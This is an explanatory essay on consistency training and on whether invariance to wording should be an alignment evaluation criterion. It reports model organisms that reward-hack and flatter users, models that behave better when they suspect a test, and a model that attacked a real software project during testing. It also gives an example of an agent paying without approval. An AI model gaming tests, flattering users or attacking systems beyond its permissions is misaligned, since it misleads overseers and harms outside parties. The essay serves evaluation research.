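Both versions produce large, statistically clear reductions in reward hacking and emergent misalignment. The rise in sycophancy is also large and statistically clear for the activation version, but not for the output version, where sycophancy fell in 7 of 20 runs.

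Africa and Mani think the difference depends on how consistently a fault appears across formats. If a model games a test only when asked in one format, a filter for agreement between formats removes that answer from the training data. If it flatters the user in every format, the flattery passes the filter and the model trains on more of it. As evidence, they report that the sycophantic answers followed a rigid template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied a lot. They also found that answers from a small and a large model differed about ten times as much on the reward-hacking prompts as on the sycophancy prompts. This comparison is fairly indirect evidence because it compares two models rather than one model across several formats, and arithmetic questions leave less room for variety anyway.

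These results don't contradict the improvement in Gemini, because Gemini's answers to clean prompts were mostly free of sycophancy, while the model organisms' were often sycophantic. Copying those sycophantic answers explains why the sycophancy persisted, but not why it increased.

### Picking the highest-scoring answer

Selection may be one reason for the growth. Several of the methods generate multiple answers and train on the one with the highest score, such as the model's confidence. Africa and Mani prove that if the probability of an answer being bad never falls as its score rises, picking the top-scoring answer gives a bad one at least as often as picking at random, and the risk never falls as the number of candidates grows. If that probability never rises with the score, the reverse is true.

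Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one, and that 40% of the high-scoring answers flatter the user, compared with 20% of the low-scoring ones. An answer picked at random flatters 30% of the time. The better of two answers is a high-scoring one three times out of four, so it flatters

0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 20% = 35%

of the time. With four candidates, the figure is 38.75%. If the low-scoring answers were the flattering ones, selection would help instead, lowering the rate to 25% with two candidates and 21.25% with four. If score and flattery were unrelated, it would stay at 30% however many answers the model generated.

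In the experiments, scores usually had little relation to bad behaviour. In one typical case, the share of bad answers varied only between 47% and 56% across the range of scores. Training on a single unselected answer also reduced reward hacking about as well as choosing among several. Africa and Mani conclude that selection usually isn't the main cause, and that the overall difference between the training answers and the model's usual ones matters more.

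They make an exception for sycophancy. Training on one unselected answer per prompt lowered it by only 0.7 points, while training on revised drafts raised it by 7.8. But the activation version raised sycophancy the most without choosing among answers, so selection can't fully explain the sycophancy results either.

The danger may also be smaller for the instruction-trained models most people use. Among the Llama models, sycophancy hardly changed in those with instruction training but rose by an average of 19.8 points in those without it. The increase in compliance with harmful requests is harder to dismiss, since the score for it rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113. But further training of almost any kind can weaken refusals, so training for consistency may not be the cause.

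### More consistent without better judgment

A model can also become more consistent while its judgment gets slightly worse. *Consistency Is Not Validity* trained Gemma 4 4B to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. The model compared its own arguments in pairs, and the arguments it preferred earned a higher reward. The reward was for the quality of the argument, so this wasn't strictly consistency training, but the model's verdicts became more consistent anyway. On ambiguous moral scenarios, reversing the order of the options changed 14.3% of its verdicts before training and 6.6% afterwards.

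Meanwhile, the share of advice posts in which the model accepted the user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict starts from the easiest premise available, which is the one in the prompt. They didn't test this, but another result fits it. Adding four worked examples to the original model's prompt, with no training, cut the flips to 2.1% and raised acceptance of the user's framing to 29.0%.

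Training didn't make the model more consistent on every task. When the trained model judged pairs of arguments written by people, reversing their order changed its preference 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training. These results come from one small model with a single training run for each setup, and the losses are only a few points. They show that a model can become more consistent without gaining better judgment, but not that this usually happens.

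### What a developer would have to check

Before training, a developer should first check the model's clean answers. Consistency training can extend a good response to new forms of a prompt, but it can't supply one that the model never gives, so the developer has to remove or correct bad examples. If the model is already sycophantic, Africa and Mani recommend fixing that first. The developer also has to judge from its content whether the added text is really irrelevant, because the loss doesn't measure that. For methods that choose among several answers, grading a sample by hand helps show whether the high-scoring answers reflect worse behavior.

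After training, the developer needs to do more than repeat the training test on new questions, because the model may have learned to ignore hints only at the start of a prompt. The tests should include forms that were absent from training, correct hints, and harmless requests that look dangerous. Given what happened to Gemma's resistance to jailbreaks, the developer should also test general ability and check for apparently unrelated faults. Someone should read the model's reasoning to see whether it still mentions hints that influence its answers.

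A control helps show how much of any improvement comes from consistency. Gupta and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma on its own answers without any hints in the prompts, and this alone produced two-thirds of the output version's benefit on the hint that version was trained to resist. The tests also need repeating after any later training. In the same study, 125 further steps on harmless data made every model, including the original, follow wrong hints more often, so part of the apparent relapse was not caused by the consistency training wearing off.

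For agents, the most useful training pair would be a request in conversation and the same request with tools available. None of these experiments trained on such pairs. A developer who wants refusals to carry over to actions would have to build these pairs, then count unsafe tool calls instead of relying on what the model writes.

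## Should invariance to representation be a criterion in alignment evaluation?

Consistency training can spread a model's faults to more forms of a request, so consistency alone is a poor goal for alignment. It could still be useful in evaluation. For example, a developer might have to show before release that a model keeps to its rules when a request is reworded, translated or moved to another setting. Testing a model on several forms of a request is much easier to justify than requiring the same behaviour on all of them.

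### Testing in one form, using in another

A test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests in English conversation is evidence about its use in other languages or with tools only to the extent that its behaviour carries over. It often carries over only in part. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, made an unsafe tool call on 23% of the requests it had refused in conversation. Developers therefore have to test the other forms too, or show that results in one form predict results in another. Trhlik and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from tests with news articles and vlogs, writing that safety guarantees under one framing "provide limited assurance in another".

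This argument applies even if the model should behave differently in different settings. If a model had good reasons to be stricter in conversation than with tools, a test in conversation would still be poor evidence of how it behaves with tools. The argument is weaker for a product that uses only one form. If a company's message filter always receives the same policy in the same layout, the company can test it with that policy and layout and vary only the messages.

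### The disease problem

Another argument treats inconsistency as a fault in itself. Its best-known example comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, in which Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of 152 students, 72% chose the first.

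Another 155 students read descriptions of the same two programs in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. The second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 people would. Only 22% of these students chose the certain program.

In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman called invariance an essential condition for any theory of how people ought to choose. The argument has two premises: a choice should depend on what will happen, and what will happen is the same under both descriptions. If both premises are true, anyone who switches programs when the description changes has made at least one mistake, unless the two programs are exactly equally good.

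Inconsistent attitudes can also cost people money. In the 1981 study, 150 people chose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and at the same time between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Of these, 73% took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair is $10 better either way, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 people the two combinations already added up, all of them chose the better one.

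This matters for models because one model may make thousands of decisions for the same company, which bears their combined result. But the example shows only that some inconsistent choices do harm when combined. Many others never combine this way.

### Like cases

Fairness is a different reason for invariance, because it concerns how a model treats one person compared with another. Suppose two patients with the same symptoms ask a model the same question, one in clinical terms and the other in everyday words. They have an equal claim to an answer. If the model helps only the first, it treats the second worse for a reason unrelated to need.

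The argument depends on the two cases being alike. A critic could say that clinical vocabulary suggests medical training, and that a trained person can safely receive more detail. The wording would then give the model relevant information about the user. This is the most common objection to treating invariance as a requirement.

### When the wording carries information

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that two descriptions must be "information equivalent" as well as logically equivalent, which means that nobody could learn anything relevant to the choice from which description the speaker used.

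In one of their experiments, people started with a full cup of water and an empty one. They had to pour water from one into the other and then place a "half-empty" cup at the edge of the table. Both cups now held the same amount, but people tended to choose the one that had been full. Speakers therefore tend to call a cup half empty when it used to contain more, and a listener who hears "half empty" can reasonably infer that the cup was once full.

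The same reasoning applies to evaluations. An earlier study found that people playing research supervisors gave a team more money when its record was described as 30 successes in 50 projects than when it was described as 20 failures in 50. Sher and McKenzie found that speakers are more likely to mention successes when describing a strong team. The description therefore reveals something about the speaker's opinion, and it may be reasonable to give that opinion some weight.

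The wording of a request can be evidence of the user's intent. "What is the largest safe dose of this drug?" and "What is the smallest dangerous dose?" have nearly the same answer, but the second question is more likely to come from someone planning to overdose, so a model that responds to it with more care has not made an error.

This objection is a good reason to choose test cases carefully, but testers can check how far it applies. If a frame matters because of what it reveals, its effect should shrink when the listener already has that information. In an experiment described in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025), people valued a basketball player more highly when he "made 40% of shots" than when he "missed 60%". The effect was much smaller among people who knew a lot about basketball, presumably because they already knew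 what a typical player scores. The same people showed an ordinary framing effect on a medical question, so they weren't immune to framing.

If a tester suspects that two versions of a prompt get different answers because they convey different information, the tester could also state that information in both. For example, both versions of the drug question could say that a pharmacist is preparing a warning label. Changing "safe" to "dangerous" should then make little difference to the model's answer. If it still makes a large difference, information about the user's purpose is a poor explanation for it.

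The objection is also weaker for some examples. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that it explains the disease problem, where both programs receive the same kind of description. It also has little force for formatting, because a user who types a dash instead of a colon reveals almost nothing about the right answer.

Even when a frame carries information, the listener need not believe it. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, showed people a report about a study in which girls and boys did equally well at maths. Half read that girls do as well as boys, which subtly makes boys the standard, and half read that boys do as well as girls. Among people who didn't cite these sentences as influential, 77% of those who read the first version said that boys were naturally more skilled, compared with 35% of those who read the second. Among people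 who did cite them, the figures were 51% and 29%.

People who were better at inferring what such sentences imply were more likely to accept the implication. Sensitivity to wording can therefore come from understanding speakers well. But the report described evidence of *equal* performance, so people who accepted the implication adopted a belief the evidence didn't support. A model should notice what a user implies and still judge the question on its merits. Otherwise, its skill at reading people will make it sycophantic.

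### When neither answer is wrong

McKenzie and colleagues also question the assumption that one option must be best. Suppose someone gives the first of two qualities between two and three times as much weight as the second. An option that scores 5 on both qualities then beats one that scores 4 and 6, because a point on the first quality is worth at least two on the second and the other option gains only one. But if the other option scores 4 and 7.5, it gains 2.5 points, and the person's values don't settle which is better. Choosing either one is then not a mistake, even if the person's choice changes with the wording.

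Conflicting values can have a similar effect. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2020 that a person can rationally value something differently under two frames, even when they know it is the same thing. In one of his examples, the Greek king Agamemnon must sacrifice his daughter so that his fleet can sail. He would rather follow the goddess's will than fail his people, but he would rather fail his people than murder his daughter. He knows that following the goddess's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez holds that looking at the act both ways is part of taking a hard decision seriously.

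*Frames trade offs and perspectives* (2022) replies that such cases are ordinary trade-offs. Agamemnon cares about obedience and about his daughter, and the act affects both. Each frame draws attention to one aspect, but someone who has thought the decision through should consider both, whichever description they hear.

This reply suggests a better test for models. A tester can state both considerations in each version of a dilemma, rather than one in each, and vary only which comes first or is worded more vividly. A model that still changes its answer has not simply overlooked a consideration. The tester can also accept "this is a close call" as an answer, since a model with no settled preference should be able to say so.

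Incomplete preferences do not excuse breaking a clear rule. If a hospital forbids staff to open a patient's record without permission, doing so is wrong however the act is described, because the hospital's values are complete on this point.

Close calls are a weaker excuse for inconsistency when the choice affects different people. Suppose a model could reasonably either grant or refuse borderline requests for help. If it usually grants them in English and refuses them in Hindi, the language of the request determines who gets help, and the people refused can fairly complain, even though no single decision is wrong. Similarly, a hospital with too few beds may have no best way to choose between two patients, but it still shouldn't choose by accent.

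### Who decides which forms are equivalent?

Someone has to judge which differences between two prompts matter, and for questions of value this is partly a moral judgment. Hwang and colleagues tried to change the framing of decisions without changing the facts. An automatic check of how well their rewrites preserved the facts gave average scores of 4.44 to 4.96, apparently out of 5. But one rewrite changed "harmful ideology" to "a contested idea", which hardly keeps the facts the same.

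Their medical cases raise the same problem. The models chose which patients to treat first, and the researchers then described the rejected option by its immediate effects and the chosen option by its long-term effects. This changed 55% to 79% of decisions in three small open models, while paraphrasing changed 13% to 42%. But urgency is one of the main reasons to treat one patient before another, so a model told that a treatment has immediate effects may be right to change its decision.

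Tversky and Kahneman addressed this difficulty in their 1986 paper by counting two descriptions as the same problem if the person choosing would, on reflection, regard them as the same, so nobody else has to decide what is equivalent. One could apply this standard to a model by asking it whether two prompts deserve the same answer, then checking whether it gives the same answer to both.

The evidence from people gives this standard only mixed support. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 1993 study of people who had answered the two versions of the disease problem differently. In one experiment, 69% of them said afterwards that the versions should be treated the same, and in another, 47% did. In newer work by McKenzie and colleagues, participants saw both versions of a modified disease problem. The certain option was chosen by 71% in the version about gains and 55% in the version about losses,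 and about a fifth of participants changed their answer. On average, participants rated answering the two versions differently as slightly reasonable, and arguments for and against invariance barely changed their ratings. These newer figures cover only the 53% who passed a fairly hard comprehension check, so they may not represent people in general.

Letting the model decide whether two prompts differ also has a weakness, because it could excuse any inconsistency by saying that they do. For a safety rule, whoever wrote the rule is a better judge. That person can list in advance which facts should change the outcome, and the tester can publish the list so that others can dispute it. Some cases will be hard to classify, but few people would consider a change from capital letters to lower case one of them.

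### People fail the standard, and bad models can pass it

Demanding invariance from models may seem unfair if people violate it, and even experts can. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study of lung cancer treatments in which experienced physicians were as sensitive as patients to whether the statistics gave survival or death rates.

This is a good argument against requiring perfect invariance, and a reason to test people on the same items before calling a model's flip rate high. But the flips can still do harm. A hospital can ask a second doctor, who may have heard the case described differently, but a second copy of a model shares the first one's weaknesses. Users can also keep rewording a request until one version works, then share it.

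A bad model can pass an invariance test. The model in *Consistency Is Not Validity* became more consistent while its moral judgment got slightly worse, so evaluations that use invariance as a criterion should also measure whether the behaviour is right.

McKenzie and colleagues go further, arguing that if we know which choices are good, we can check for those directly and don't need consistency. If we don't know, they argue, consistency won't help us identify them. Both points are partly right. But knowing the correct answer doesn't show us whether a model will give it when the problem takes a form nobody has tried. And when nobody knows the correct answer, two conflicting verdicts on the same case still help a reviewer see where to look, even if both turn out to be defensible.

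### When the model recognises the test

A tester can vary the wording, language and tools, but every version is still a test. If the model distinguishes tests from real use, moving from one to the other is also a change of representation, and before release the tester can observe only how the model behaves in tests.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in a share q of test runs, and misbehaves in a share u of the others, the tester measures a failure rate of

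(1 − q) × u.

Suppose a model fails in 1% of test runs, suspects a test in 80% of runs, and fails only when it doesn't suspect one. Its failure rate in the runs without suspicion is then 5%. If the model rarely suspects a test in real use, its failure rate there could be about five times what the tester reported. Adding more wordings won't fix this if the model recognises all of them as tests.

A model can also look more dangerous than it is if it recognises that it is in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra usually recognised that its tool results were fabricated in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, which may partly explain its attacks there. A pilot who crashes on purpose in a simulator isn't reckless, and a model's attacks in what it knows is a simulation may likewise not show that it would attack real systems.

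That defence fails when the model is wrong or unsure about whether its surroundings are real. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test. For agents with internet access, a rule against attacking outsiders should therefore apply unless the task explicitly permits the attack. The model can then obey the rule without having to work out whether its surroundings are real.

Testers can reduce the problem by starting from records of real work, as the institute did when it replayed the Mythos 5 incident. They can also run the same scenario with more and fewer signs that it is real. If misbehaviour rises steadily as those signs accumulate, the ordinary test probably underestimates it. Looking only at runs in which the model never mentions a test is less reliable, because a model may suspect one without saying so. After release, a developer can compare the test results with what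 the model does in similar real tasks, though by then any harm has already happened.

### What evaluators report now

Most benchmarks still present each item in a single standard form, according to Zhou and colleagues. Trhlik and colleagues say that checks on models' values have mainly covered small changes such as paraphrases, layout and the order of options. Such checks don't show whether a model's priorities hold when it is writing an article or using a tool.

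Some laboratory and government reports go further. Trhlik and colleagues mention a recent Anthropic system card, a document in which a developer describes a model and its testing, that reported substantial shifts in a model's preferences depending on who asked and how. However, the test covered only one family of models and a narrow scenario about the model's welfare. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 investigation of Mythos 5 reported both what models said about an attack and whether they carried it out.

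Both studies examine particular behaviours. They don't establish a general practice of publishing every safety score with results from other forms of the same test, and it is unclear whether any official guidance yet requires this.

### Reporting, scoring and release

The least demanding way to use the criterion is to require evaluators to report how results vary across forms. They would publish the score for each form, the union rate, the number of forms and the noise floor. Readers could then judge the differences without first agreeing that the model should have behaved the same way on every form. Zhou and colleagues argue that a safety score should reflect uncertainty from the choice of wording, just as it reflects uncertainty from random variation between runs.

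A range of averages isn't enough, because in Zhou and colleagues' data Gemini 2.5 Pro's union rate was 27.8%, 12.9 points above its rate in the worst single form. The main drawback of reporting the union rate is the extra testing. Readers also need to know how the evaluator chose the forms. As Zhou and colleagues point out, their five forms are not a sample from any defined population, so 27.8% is not an estimate of how many requests would fail for ordinary users.

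Scoring invariance as a property of the model requires a firmer judgment about which prompts are equivalent. Under the formula from Pres and colleagues, for example, a model's answers to a pair of prompts can't lower its score if the tester doesn't count the pair as equivalent. The score is therefore reliable only if the pairs are well chosen, and a developer who chooses them could raise it by leaving out pairs that the model answers inconsistently.

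A useful score also has to reward correct behaviour. One option is to measure the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely in every form and the share of harmless requests that it answers helpfully in every form, and report the lower of the two. A model that refuses everything would score zero.

Such a test needs many items if the aim is to rank forms or models. Zhou and colleagues used 370 requests, but in a typical comparison between two forms, only 26 responses changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse. With so few changes, they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if at least about 78% of the changes went in the same direction.

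A threshold for release should limit harmful behaviour in any tested form, not the flip rate. Suppose a model fails on 10% of requests in one form and on none in another. A developer could reduce the flip rate to zero by making the model fail on the same 10% in both forms.

The limit also has to be low enough to matter, and showing that takes many trials. Zero failures in 370 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. Twenty rewordings of one request don't count as 20 independent trials, because they tend to fail together.

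The tester would have to keep some forms secret so that the developer can't train on them, and replace them once they leak. Someone also needs the authority to settle disputes about whether two forms are equivalent before the results are known, since a disputed case could determine whether a product goes on sale. Nobody is close to meeting these conditions for general moral views, but they are more realistic for a narrow rule about an action that software can check.

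### An agent that must not pay without approval

The most defensible version of the criterion requires whoever writes a rule to first list the facts that should affect the outcome. The model must then obey the rule in every representation that leaves those facts unchanged, and change its action when one of them changes.

Suppose an agent may not send a payment unless the customer has approved it. The author lists that approval as the only relevant fact. The wording of the request, its language and the layout of the software should make no difference.

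| Result | First version | Second version | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | An employee asks in chat for a payment that the customer hasn't approved | The same request arrives in accounting software with a payment tool | Declines in both, and goes ahead in both once the customer approves |
| Fail | The same chat request | The same request with the tool | Declines in chat but pays with the tool, although the screen shows that approval is missing |
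| Disputed | The request mentions that the customer has given standing permission for routine bills | The request mentions that the customer hasn't approved this bill individually | Pays in the first and asks the customer in the second |

In chat, the agent has no payment tool, so it counts as going ahead if it agrees to make the payment or explains how to make it. Whether the agent passes also depends on how it handles the approved payment, because an agent that never pays anyone would decline both unapproved requests too.

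The failure is clear because the customer's decision and the agent's knowledge of it are the same in each version. If anything, using the tool requires more care.

In the disputed case, both statements are true of the same customer, and the agent can read the full record each time. Suppose the bill is twice its usual size. If standing permission counts as approval, the agent is allowed to pay and is only being cautious when it asks, so it has broken no rule. If the rule requires approval of each bill, the first payment is a violation. The two requests may also reflect different opinions about whether the permission applies, but the employee's opinion is not a substitute for the customer's approval.

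More testing can't settle what the author meant by "approved". Until the author decides, the tester should report disputed cases separately. With 84 passes, 6 failures and 10 disputed cases, for example, the failure rate is between 6% and 16%. If the author decides that standing permission doesn't cover unusually large bills, paying this bill counts as a failure in both versions.
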